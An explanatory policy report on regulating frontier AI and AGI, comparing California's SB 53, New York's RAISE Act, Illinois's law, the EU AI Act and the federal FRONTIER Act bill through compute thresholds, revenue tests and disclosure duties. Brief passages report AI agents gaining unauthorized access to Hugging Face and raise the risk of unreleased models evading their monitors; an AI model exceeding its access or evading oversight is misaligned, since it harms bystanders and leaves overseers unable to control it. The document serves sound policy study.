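# How governments can regulate artificial general intelligence

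## What are governments trying to regulate, and with what tools?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks. Several companies are trying to build it, and governments have begun to supervise the work. AGI has no agreed legal definition, and the main laws do not mention it by name. They cover "frontier models" or "general-purpose AI models", which lawmakers identify mainly by the amount of computation used to train them. Governments that want to regulate AGI therefore regulate today's most capable models, on the assumption that AGI will develop from them.

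Superintelligence usually means AI that surpasses people in every domain. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* places it after narrow AI, which does single tasks, and human-equivalent AGI. The US government now uses the word differently. On September 29, 2026, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". According to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace 'AI' With 'Super Intelligence'*, the new term covers the same systems as the existing statutory definition of AI. That definition is broad enough to include a spam filter, so a federal document about "super intelligence" may concern ordinary software.

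### From training run to release

A model begins as a very large set of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model huge quantities of text, has it predict the next fragment, and adjusts the weights to improve its predictions. The developer then trains the model further with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, which rewards better output. Lawmakers use training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations performed in training, as a rough proxy for capability. The US threshold is usually 10^26 operations. Ten thousand chips, each running continuously at 10^15 operations per second, would take about 116 days to reach it.

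Developers then test whether the model can help someone make a biological weapon or break into computer networks, and whether it behaves deceptively. Some also let outsiders test it. By mid-2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department body that tests frontier models, had agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft, xAI, Anthropic and OpenAI for testing before release, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Washington think tank CSIS.

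Companies can release a model in several ways. Most leading American companies keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish the weights, which lets anyone copy and alter the model and makes it impossible to recall. A company can also restrict access to chosen customers, as Anthropic did in April 2026 with Mythos, a model that reportedly found thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human help.

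An AI model can have major effects before its release. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes in *Policy on the AI Exponential* that AI already produces most of the code at major AI companies. If models help build their successors, their most consequential use may take place inside the company. This process could lead to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build the next generation with little human involvement. An unreleased model can also evade the staff who monitor it, and thieves can steal its weights. A law that applies only once a model is released would not cover any of these cases.

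California's frontier AI law, SB 53, defines "deploy" as making a model available to a third party, excluding access for developing or evaluating it (archived in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). A model used only in-house therefore doesn't count as deployed, so the law adds separate duties for internal use. The largest developers must explain how they manage catastrophic risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around its overseers. By default, they must also send the state a summary of their assessments of these risks every three months.

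### The case for rules, and the case for waiting

Much of the argument for regulation is that AI developers may not pay for the harm their systems do to others. In July 2026, a large number of AI agents gained unauthorized access to Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) calls this the most notable of a recent wave of breaches by autonomous AI. Hugging Face was a bystander, and economists call the cost of harm to a bystander an externality. A developer that does not pay for such harm has too little reason to spend money on preventing it. The same reasoning applies to larger dangers that worry lawmakers, such as an engineered pandemic, where the victims would mostly be people who never used the model and the damage would exceed what any company could pay.

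Developers also know far more about their models than anyone else does, because they see the unreleased versions and the failed tests. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, in which only three of seven leading firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism. Some of the other four may have tested without reporting it. Outsiders could not tell, which is a fair argument for compulsory disclosure even if every firm was behaving well.

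Competition can also discourage caution. A company that holds a model back for two months of extra testing may lose customers to one that doesn't. *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026) reports remarks by Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who blames "race dynamics" for unsafe decisions by frontier developers. It also reports that OpenAI halted the rollout of a new model over safety concerns on September 28, 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the next day that the company was pacing itself, which sometimes meant not training a model at all. Companies can therefore be cautious despite competition, but one that pauses voluntarily can resume as soon as a rival pulls ahead. A rule that binds every developer removes the worry about rivals, at least within the country that makes the rule.

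The case against regulating early is that governments don't yet know enough, and it is stronger than its critics sometimes admit. Amodei gives two versions. The first, associated with the economist Friedrich Hayek, is that regulators often lack the information to make complicated trade-offs well, so their rules can be both burdensome and useless. The second is the Collingridge dilemma, in which a technology's effects may not become clear until it is too late to manage them easily. Amodei recalls that in 2023 and 2024 Anthropic could see that models might one day help make biological weapons, but not what form the danger would take or how to test for it. A detailed law written then would probably have imposed pointless paperwork on companies and missed the real hazards.

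Rules also become outdated quickly. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed an earlier and stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024, he objected that it covered only the most expensive models, while smaller and specialized ones might be just as dangerous. An early version of New York's bill covered cheap "distilled" models, which learn from the outputs of larger ones. CSIS thinks legislators added this provision because of alarm over a model that the Chinese company DeepSeek released in January 2025. The final text omits the provision.

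The Collingridge dilemma is a reason not to write detailed technical mandates too soon, but it is also a reason not to wait for certainty. It favors early measures that produce information and are easy to revise. Anthropic took roughly this path. It backed disclosure laws in 2025 and early 2026, and after Mythos, Amodei concluded that the dangers were definite enough to justify mandatory testing and government power to block a release. His position calls for some caution, since his company would be among those regulated, and large companies can often absorb compliance costs that would put a smaller competitor out of business. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection and competition agency, has warned against letting companies use safety fears to lobby for rules that keep rivals out.

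### What "human rights" and "public interest" mean in law

Besides safety, governments want to protect human rights, which are entitlements that treaties and constitutions guarantee to every person, such as privacy, free expression, a fair trial and equal treatment. Treaties such as the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights bind states and do not usually bind companies directly, but they require states to protect people from abuse by others. States do this through ordinary statutes on matters like data protection and discrimination. The European Union has its own binding list of rights, the Charter of Fundamental Rights.

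"Public interest" has no general definition. Legislatures write the phrase into statutes and leave agencies or courts to decide what it means in a particular case. The US Federal Communications Commission, for example, grants broadcasting licenses according to the "public interest, convenience, and necessity". Governments also invoke the public interest to justify limits on rights such as property, and courts in many legal systems then ask whether the limit is proportionate.

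A law's wording determines which harms it covers. The EU requires providers of the most advanced models to address systemic risks, including threats to fundamental rights (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The American frontier laws focus on catastrophe, which SB 53 defines as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of property damage, from one incident. A model that discriminated against a million job applicants would fall outside that definition, though other laws might cover it.

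### The tools, from weakest to strongest

The lightest tool is a voluntary pledge. On September 29, 2026, the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI's parent SpaceX signed a one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Trump. It commits their companies to internal controls, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to review the results. Trump called it "morally binding", but Baker Botts notes that it has no formal enforcement mechanism. At a December 3 meeting with the administration, the companies agreed to hire the auditor by the end of 2026 and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

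Companies have a poor record of keeping earlier pledges. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Seoul Frontier AI Safety Commitments, promising safety plans for their strongest models. CSIS cites a watchdog group's tracker that gave Anthropic a B-minus for keeping its word and the other leading developers a C or worse.

Disclosure rules go a step further because they carry legal force. A developer must publish its safety framework (a written plan for finding and limiting severe risks), describe the risks of each new model, and tell the authorities about serious incidents. The developer still decides what is safe enough, but others can read the plan, and making a false statement about it is illegal. CSIS compared nine policy frameworks, from state bills to company proposals, and found that all of them call for developers to write a safety framework, assess and reduce the risks, and publish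 the plan, with redactions if necessary.

Outside verification means that someone other than the developer does the checking. Companies have resisted this more than disclosure. Drafts of both the California and New York laws required outside evaluators or auditors, but legislators removed those requirements from the final versions, while Illinois kept its own.

With permission or stop orders, the government decides whether a model can be released or stay in use. It can require approval before a model goes on sale, as aviation regulators do with aircraft, or it can let developers release models freely and step in when one proves dangerous. SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut a model down completely, and CSIS reports that none of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York has revived the idea. But the federal government has used older law to restrict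 particular models. On June 12, 2026, it issued an export control directive that blocked non-US citizens from accessing Mythos and Fable, two Anthropic models.

Prohibition is the strongest tool, and governments have so far applied it to uses of AI. The EU, for example, bans systems that manipulate people harmfully or score them unfairly in ways that threaten their rights. None of the five instruments described below bans training a model, however capable.

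Liability and rights law apply alongside all of these, whether or not a special AI law exists. Courts can order a company to pay for harm, and agencies can enforce consumer protection or discrimination law against an AI developer as against anyone else. The FTC has opened an investigation into several AI companies under its existing powers over unfair and deceptive practices. Trump has also set up a federal task force that is considering how current liability law could hold developers to account. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026), the task force was announced on October 4 and has 120 days to report on AI's risks and opportunities, so its report is due around the start of February 2027.

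### The main laws, and one bill

The EU enacted its AI Act in June 2024. The act covers many kinds of AI, but its heaviest duties on model developers apply only to general-purpose models with systemic risk. A general-purpose model is presumed to pose systemic risk if its training used at least 10^25 operations. The European Commission's AI Office gained the power to enforce the rules for general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, and a voluntary Code of Practice explains those rules in more detail.

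California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, was the first US law on frontier AI safety. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as a milder successor to the vetoed SB 1047. Governor Newsom signed SB 53 on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and most of its requirements apply to developers with annual revenue above $500 million.

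New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act uses the same two thresholds. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025, then signed the final, amended version, which is closer to California's law, on March 27, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027. A new office inside the state's financial regulator will have authority to write rules under it, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley.

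Illinois followed with SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes it as the first state law to require independent audits of frontier developers. The act takes effect on January 1, 2027, but the audits and safety frameworks become compulsory only a year later (Davis Wright Tremaine, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026). Illinois lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market (Dougherty, 2026), so a developer can hardly avoid them.

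Congress has passed nothing comparable. The leading federal proposal is the FRONTIER Act, announced on July 23, 2026 with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI*, 2026). Under the bill, the Commerce Department would oversee developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations and license private bodies, called independent verification organizations, to assess the largest of those developers (U.S. House of Representatives, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). The bill went to two House committees the day it was introduced and has not become law.

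### Washington in December 2026

The bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January, and Democrats will have majorities in both chambers of the next one. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that they won at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 of 100 Senate seats, in the November midterms. It also cites an NBC exit poll in which more than half of voters said AI and data centers weighed heavily on their choice. Lori Trahan, the FRONTIER Act's lead Democratic sponsor, is rewriting it and may go ahead without Obernolte, her Republican co-author. The new draft would add audit and disclosure requirements for recursive self-improvement and would override only state laws weaker than the federal one.

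Democrats have not yet settled how to handle AI. Hakeem Jeffries, who is set to become House speaker, has left open the idea of a special committee on AI, but some incoming committee chairs are lobbying against it to protect their own jurisdiction. The party's majorities also don't guarantee a law. Most bills need 60 votes to get past a filibuster in the Senate, so Democrats will need at least four Republicans there. Trump, who said on the day of the accord that he would "never stifle" the technology, can still veto a bill, and overriding a veto would take 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate if every member voted. According to the accord, it may make sense over time to turn its steps into law, which leaves some room for a deal. States face fewer obstacles. Democrats will hold 30 governorships, their first majority since 2011, and the election gave them full control of six more state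 governments.

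## Which developers and models should the law cover?

Lawmakers can decide which AI developers a law covers in four ways: by the computation used to develop a model, the size of the company behind it, what the model can do, or an official's case-by-case decision. Most frontier AI laws combine at least two of these. A developer outside the definition has no obligations under the rest of the statute, even if its model proves dangerous.

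A law could also cover businesses other than developers. CSIS points out that the vetoed SB 1047 would have put duties on auditors and companies that supply computing power, while SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply only to model developers.

### Counting computation and money

A developer knows roughly how many operations a training run will take before it starts, so with a compute threshold it can tell in advance whether the law applies, which is impossible with a test of the finished model. The thresholds are also far above the compute that universities and most startups use. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) recommends compute as a first filter to identify models that deserve a closer look. Regulators would then use evaluations and risk assessments to choose the precautions, and would update the threshold as the technology changed.

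The EU sets its threshold at 10^25 training operations, and the main American laws set theirs at 10^26. A model trained with 5 x 10^25 operations is therefore presumed to pose systemic risk in the EU but isn't a frontier model under California law.

American lawmakers add a revenue test to spare smaller firms the heavier duties. Under California's SB 53, a "frontier developer" is one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations. A "large frontier developer" must also have had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year, counting its affiliates. Smaller frontier developers still have to publish a basic report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents. According to a California State Assembly committee analysis, lawmakers narrowed the bill to placate opponents. They raised the revenue test from $100 million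 to $500 million, dropped models below the compute threshold, and removed a proposed power for the Attorney General to adjust the definition by regulation. In the findings of *California SB 53* (2025), the California Legislature acknowledged that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose catastrophic risk and need further legislation.

The federal FRONTIER Act has three tiers. The lowest covers anyone who has trained or begun to train a model above 10^26 operations. A developer moves up to the "large" tier if, over the previous 36 months, it took in more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI development. The "very large" tier requires more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending over the same period. The text introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives requires a company to meet both the revenue and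 spending tests, so a company that meets only one stays in the tier below. The $50 million revenue threshold averages about $17 million a year, far lower than California's. Spending includes training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, however the company treats it in its accounts.

According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Trahan's office, all frontier developers must publish a report with each new model and report critical safety incidents. Large developers must also publish a safety framework and undergo a yearly audit, and very large ones must also hire a licensed independent verification organization (IVO).

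These American thresholds apply only to "foundation models", which are trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. A system trained only on protein data would be exempt at any size. Governor Newsom complained in 2024 that SB 1047 left out dangerous specialized models, and the law he signed a year later also leaves them out.

### How efficiency erodes the compute line

Developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less computation. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used a statistical method to put many tests on a single scale, which let them compare models that had never been given the same test. They estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10^26 operations today will take about 1.7 x 10^25 in a year, and will fall below the EU's threshold of 10^25 after roughly 15 months.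 Because the threshold is fixed, more capable models will fall below it each year.

In the United States, most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 were not frontier models under California law, so SB 53 did not require a report on them. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), by Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in December that most of that year's models took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, including some that advanced the frontier. The figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training, according to a company clarification relayed on the forum LessWrong in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026). Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement is consistent with Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, having used more. Anthropic has argued for a lower threshold, so the disclosure supports its own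 policy position. But it also suggests that current law regulates the company's models less than outsiders assumed, which a firm trying to look tightly supervised would be unlikely to admit.

According to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 称今年多数 Claude 模型训练算力低于 10²⁶ FLOPs* (ITHome), Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, wrote that relying only on a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOPs had left the July break-in at Hugging Face outside regulation. Pho (2026) had reported in September, in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, that SB 53 missed a hack involving OpenAI. State senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, called SB 53's narrower scope a mistake.

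Since June 2026, Anthropic has recommended a threshold of 10^25 for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the change to affect Anthropic more than most of its rivals, because the company believes it trains models more efficiently than they do. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, objects that a draft bill from Anthropic with that threshold would eventually cover much of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He thinks some of the bill's ideas could be reasonable if they applied only to true frontier companies.

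Sacks has a point about the number of models. Kumar and Manning (2025), in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, forecast that between 103 and 306 foundation models will have crossed the 10^25 threshold by the end of 2028. They found that a relative threshold, such as one that covers every model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, would cover a steadier 14 to 16 models a year. But under a relative threshold, if one company trains a gigantic model, its rivals' models drop out of coverage even though they are no safer than before.

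If efficiency keeps improving sixfold a year, the gains will also cancel out a tenfold cut in the threshold in about 15 months, so someone has to be able to keep lowering it. The FRONTIER Act would tell the Commerce Department to set thresholds that catch the models posing catastrophic risk, taking advances in algorithmic efficiency into account. But the department would have power only to raise them. The required review every two years would consider whether an increase is warranted, although efficiency gains are nearly always a reason for a decrease. California's Department of Technology must recommend updates to SB 53's definitions every year, but only the legislature can make them. The European Commission can amend the EU's threshold through secondary legislation, which makes it the easiest to correct.

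### What counts as training

Two developers can report different training compute totals for similar work, depending on which stages they include. When EU lawmakers drafted the AI Act, the first stage, pretraining, accounted for 90 to 99 percent of training compute, according to *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends. Developers now also use a lot of compute for reinforcement learning and for generating artificial training data, and they distill large models into smaller ones. Epoch AI warns that regulatory frameworks often leave this work out.

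The FRONTIER Act counts the computation used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other substantial modification. SB 53 uses nearly the same wording. A developer who uses 7 x 10^25 operations for pretraining and 4 x 10^25 for reinforcement learning crosses the threshold under either text. Neither definition lists the computation a larger model uses to write the training data, so distillation remains a way to build a strong model with a small official total. The preamble to the EU's act is broader, and counts computation used for methods that improve a model before release, including synthetic data generation.

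It is harder to decide whom the law should cover when one company modifies another's model. SB 53 defines a frontier developer by the computing power it has used or intends to use, so a startup that lightly retrains somebody else's giant model probably doesn't become one. The FRONTIER Act is less clear, and the Commerce Department would have to write rules on which modifications are substantial. Under the European Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a model generally becomes its provider if the modification takes more than a third of the original training compute. This threshold is simple to apply, but a modification that uses little compute to remove a model's safety training would fall far below it.

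### Measuring capability and letting officials decide

If compute is a poor proxy for capability, lawmakers could base coverage on measured capability instead. A developer can't know the result until it has trained the model, and by then thieves may have stolen the weights or staff may have started using the model internally. Lawmakers would also have to choose a measure, and a bad one can rank models in the wrong order.

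In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed that companies agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training (lower is better). Anthropic's Kaplan welcomed the idea of shared measures but objected that this loss doesn't reflect reinforcement learning. ITHome's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports the losses of four OpenAI models and their scores on Anthropic's version of an index that combines many capability tests. GPT-4o and o1 had almost the same loss, about 0.904, but scored 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 had a much lower loss, 0.876, but scored only 137, while o3 scored 149 with a loss of 0.902. A cap on loss would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 before the more capable o3.

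Kaplan prefers a mix of measures, including capability tests on the finished model, tests of whether it can evade monitoring, and evidence of how much it speeds up AI research. A mix would be harder to game than a single number, but also harder to write into a statute, since a developer could dispute each result.

The EU AI Act already makes capability the legal test. A model poses systemic risk if its abilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and using more than 10^25 operations to train it only creates a presumption that it meets this test. A provider that crosses this threshold must notify the European Commission within two weeks and may argue that its model is an exception. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from its panel of independent scientists. The criteria include the model's size, training data,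 benchmark results and reach. The act presumes a high market impact once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access.

A designation power addresses the efficiency problem most directly, because officials can reach a dangerous model without waiting for new legislation. It also lets them burden one company and spare its competitor, and it gives companies less warning of their duties than a fixed threshold would. The EU's published criteria reduce that risk. The FRONTIER Act has no equivalent power, so its emergency stop orders would also reach only models above 10^26 operations.

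The EU regulates open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, more lightly. If the license is free and open and the developer publishes the weights, architecture and usage information, the developer need not prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and for businesses that build on the model. It must still have a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training data. The exemption doesn't cover models that pose systemic risk, which seems sensible because nobody can take back published weights. The FRONTIER Act's definition of a frontier model has no exemption for open-weight models, and the act lists releasing weights as an example of a change that may require a new risk assessment.

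### AGI and superintelligence in legal texts

A law aimed at AGI would need to define it by capability, which has proved difficult in the few attempts so far. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (September 23, 2026) reported that Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar had proposed a ban on superintelligence. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, gives two alternative definitions of the term. The first covers systems whose cognitive abilities equal or surpass those of people in a "broad range" of areas, or that someone could easily modify to reach that level. The second covers systems capable of planning and carrying out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing the US government.

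The ban would cover AGI as well as superintelligence in the usual sense, because a system need only match people to meet the first definition. The summary doesn't specify whether the comparison is with an average person or an expert, or how many domains make a broad range, so a prosecutor could argue that some current models already qualify. This vagueness is a serious defect in a bill that carries prison terms of up to 20 years, because American courts can strike down criminal laws that don't make clear what they forbid. The second definition is closer to the danger the sponsors have in mind, but nobody can safely run the full test, so regulators would have to infer the ability from smaller experiments.

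The executive branch's definition of "super intelligence" has no regulatory effect. President Trump's order of September 29, reprinted in Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order 'inaugurating era of Super Intelligence'*, presents the term as a better description of what frontier systems can do but keeps the scope of the existing AI statute. Business Today summarizes that statute as covering machine-based systems that make predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives. The order also gave the president's science adviser 60 days to propose legislative language for a federal definition and, MeriTalk reports, to assess whether it should replace the statutory definition of AI.

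The 60 days ended on November 28, and no proposed definition appears to be public. One may exist, since the order requires the adviser to send it to the president but not to publish it. Around the same time, Trump said that the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates public companies, would soon make the new term mandatory. A binding requirement would probably need formal rulemaking and could face a free speech challenge, according to The Straits Times' *Trump says US regulator plans to mandate use of ‘super intelligence’ term* (2026). The name change could eventually affect frontier regulation, because the FRONTIER Act takes its definition of AI from the same statute. If Congress rewrote that definition, the bill's definition would change too, but the compute threshold would still determine which developers it covers.

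Congress has mentioned AGI in at least one statute. The defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026, enacted in December 2025, required the Pentagon to set up a steering committee on the future of AI, whose work includes studying technologies that could lead to AGI. This provision concerns military planning and puts no duties on companies trying to build AGI.

### Three invented developers

Three hypothetical developers illustrate the effect of these definitions. Alder has $20 billion in annual revenue, has spent $30 billion on AI in three years, and trained its best model with 5 x 10^26 operations. Birch has no revenue, but it has spent $3 billion of investors' money in three years and trained a model with 2 x 10^26 operations. Cedar earns $600 million a year and has spent $1.5 billion in three years. Its engineers are unusually good, so its best model rivals much larger ones even though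 it was trained with only 4 x 10^25 operations.

| Developer | EU AI Act | SB 53 and RAISE Act | FRONTIER Act (bill) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alder: rich, very large model | Systemic-risk duties | Large developer, with the full duties | Very large tier, including an IVO |
| Birch: no revenue, large model | Systemic-risk duties if it offers the model in the EU | Below the revenue line, so no safety framework | Lowest tier, with no framework, audit or IVO |
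| Cedar: efficient, smaller model | Systemic-risk duties | Outside both laws | Outside the bill |

Every regime covers Alder. Birch shows the drawback of a joint test. Its $3 billion of spending is three times what the FRONTIER Act's large tier requires, but without $50 million in revenue it stays in the lowest tier. If Birch never releases its model, it also has no release to report on. It could build AGI for its own use and owe California and the federal government little more than incident reports.

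Cedar meets California's revenue test and both money tests for the federal bill's large tier, but it falls outside both tiers because they apply only to developers that have crossed 10^26 operations. The EU covers it for now. If Cedar's engineers become six times more efficient, next year's equivalent model will take about 6.7 x 10^24 operations, and the Commission would have to designate it individually to cover it.

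### Attaching duties to the developer

Some policy researchers would base coverage on the company instead of the model. In a 2025 paper for the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank, Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed triggers such as a company's spending on AI research. The measures in a proposed California ballot initiative, the *California AI Accountability and Worker Protection Act*, include a valuation above $10 billion, more than $1 billion raised for AI, more than $500 million a year in AI research spending, and more than 500 employees in AI work. To be covered, a company would also have to control a system with frontier capabilities.

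Much of the danger comes from how a company behaves across all its projects, such as how well it guards its model weights and how it uses unreleased models to build new ones. A single company-wide plan suits those risks better than a separate file for each model. The American laws measure the size of the whole company, but the framework required by the FRONTIER Act has to cover only the company's frontier models. If Alder also trained a strong model with 6 x 10^25 operations, it could leave that model out of its framework.

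Spending is also easier to check than compute because accountants already audit it. ITHome reports that McCandlish, explaining Anthropic's disclosure, said companies usually keep training compute secret for competitive reasons. A spending test of $1 billion over three years would cover all three invented labs.

A pure company test would miss a lab that reached the same capability for $200 million, or a small group that altered a powerful open-weight model in a dangerous way. It would also cover harmless products such as Alder's spam filter, which doesn't need a bioweapons evaluation, so regulators would still have to distinguish between the company's models. Owners could avoid the test by splitting a lab into smaller firms, so the FRONTIER Act counts affiliates together.

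The two approaches work better together. Spending can determine which companies need a safety framework and outside checks, and a lower compute threshold or a capability test can determine which of their models need close examination. A designation power like the EU's can then cover a cheap model that nobody expected. Anthropic's suggested 10^25 compute threshold for large developers partly combines the two approaches, and it would address some of Sacks's concern about startups if the company test were strict enough.

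A simpler way to include companies like Birch in the FRONTIER Act's large tier would be for Congress to drop the tier's revenue condition and keep its spending test. A revenue test protects companies that can't afford to comply, but a company that can spend $1 billion on AI can afford an auditor.

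## What must developers disclose, and is disclosure enough?

Frontier AI laws mostly require developers to produce documents. The main ones are a safety framework, a report on each new model and, in some places, a summary of training data. The European Union also requires a technical file that the public doesn't see. None of these documents needs official approval before a model goes on sale.

### The documents

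The most important disclosure is the safety framework, which California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to write, publish on their websites and follow. The copy of the statute in AGORA, an archive of AI laws, lists ten topics the framework must cover. Four concern dangerous models: how the company sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities, what it does when a model crosses one, how it reviews the results before release or heavy internal use, and how it manages the risks of using its models in-house. The other six are security for unreleased weights, incident response, internal governance, outside assessors, recognized standards, and updates to the framework. The company decides what to say on each topic. For example, it must describe its approach to outside assessors, but it doesn't have to hire any.

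Every frontier developer must publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified frontier model. The report must give the release date, the supported languages and types of output, the intended uses, any general restrictions, and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarize their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, and how far outside evaluators took part. Developers can put all this in a system card, the document that companies already publish with a new model. The report doesn't have to include training compute. If a company publishes no report for a model, outsiders can infer that the company puts the model's training compute below 10^26 operations, but they can't check.

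A different California law, AB 2013, has required training-data summaries since January 1, 2026. It covers generative AI systems of any size that are available to the public in California. Each summary must address twelve topics (Chambers, *Trade Secrets 2026*, 2026), including the datasets' sources, owners and approximate size, when the developer collected them, and whether they contain personal data or copyrighted work (Mondaq, *When Courts Become The Regulator*). An illustrator who suspects that a model was trained on her drawings might find a dataset and a collection period to check (Popular AI, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*, 2026), but the law doesn't expressly require a searchable list of works.

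Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires AI providers to publish a summary of their training data. The AI Office's template includes the main datasets and, for scraped text, the web domains that supplied the most content. Providers must also keep a technical file on how they trained, tested and evaluated the model, including the compute and energy used. The AI Office and national authorities can request it. Companies that build products on the model get a separate package explaining what it can and can't do.

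Article 55 also requires providers of models with systemic risk to evaluate the models, test them against deliberate attacks, reduce the risks and protect the weights. Companies that sign the Safety and Security chapter of the voluntary Code of Practice document how they meet these duties in a framework, as in California, and a report on each model. They send both to the AI Office almost unredacted, and publish summaries only where this would help assess or reduce systemic risk.

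| Rules | What the developer writes | Who sees it | What it may withhold |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Framework, release report, summaries of internal-use risk | The public, except that internal-use summaries go to a state office | Trade secrets and details that would harm security or public safety |
| RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Framework, including whether outside evaluators took part | The public | Sensitive details, through redaction |
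| EU Article 53 | Technical file, package for product makers, copyright policy, training-data summary | Regulators on request; product makers; the public for the data summary | Trade secrets, in the documents that leave the regulator's hands |
| EU Article 55, through the Code | Framework and model report | The AI Office; sometimes the public, in summary | Almost nothing from the AI Office; sensitive details from the public |

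California's law depends on journalists, researchers and watchdog groups to read what companies publish, and California officials have no routine way to see what a company blacked out. The EU relies on its officials to read much fuller documents in confidence, but European researchers may get a short summary or nothing at all.

### One release under SB 53

Suppose that Alder, the hypothetical company with $20 billion in annual revenue, trains a new model with 8 x 10^26 operations. It files nothing when training starts. It already has a framework on its website and must review that framework at least once a year. When training ends, Alder's engineers start using the model to write code, so Alder must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of internal-use risk every quarter, or on another reasonable schedule if it tells the office in writing. These summaries are exempt from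 the state's public records law.

Alder then tests the model against the thresholds in its framework. Alder has committed to adding filters and bringing in an outside reviewer before it releases any model that can guide a novice through making a pathogen. The tests show that this model can. Alder adds the filters, but the review would take six weeks and a rival is about to launch. Skipping the review would violate the framework and therefore the law.

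Alder could change the framework instead. SB 53 lets a developer revise its framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Alder could drop the promise on Monday, release the model on Tuesday and explain the change almost a month later. Its release report would have to describe the role of outside evaluators, so an attentive reader might notice the change sooner.

Alder must publish the report by the time it releases the model. No official has to read it, and there is no waiting period. Alder can remove passages to protect trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what it removed and why, as far as it can without revealing the protected information, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 does not require it to send that text to the state.

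If Alder makes a materially false statement about catastrophic risk, it breaks the law unless the statement was reasonable and made in good faith. Only California's Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is less than 0.2 percent of a large developer's annual revenue. The EU's maximum for model providers is 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. SB 53's penalties apply only to large frontier developers, so Birch, the hypothetical lab with no revenue, would have to publish a basic report but would face no fine under the law for failing to do so.

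### Why California settled on disclosure

California legislators first passed a much stricter bill, SB 1047. It would have required safety tests on some models before release, and OpenAI and other large companies fought it, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. In his September 2024 veto message, quoted by the Kiowa County Press, Governor Newsom objected that the bill applied "stringent standards to even the most basic functions" of large AI systems.

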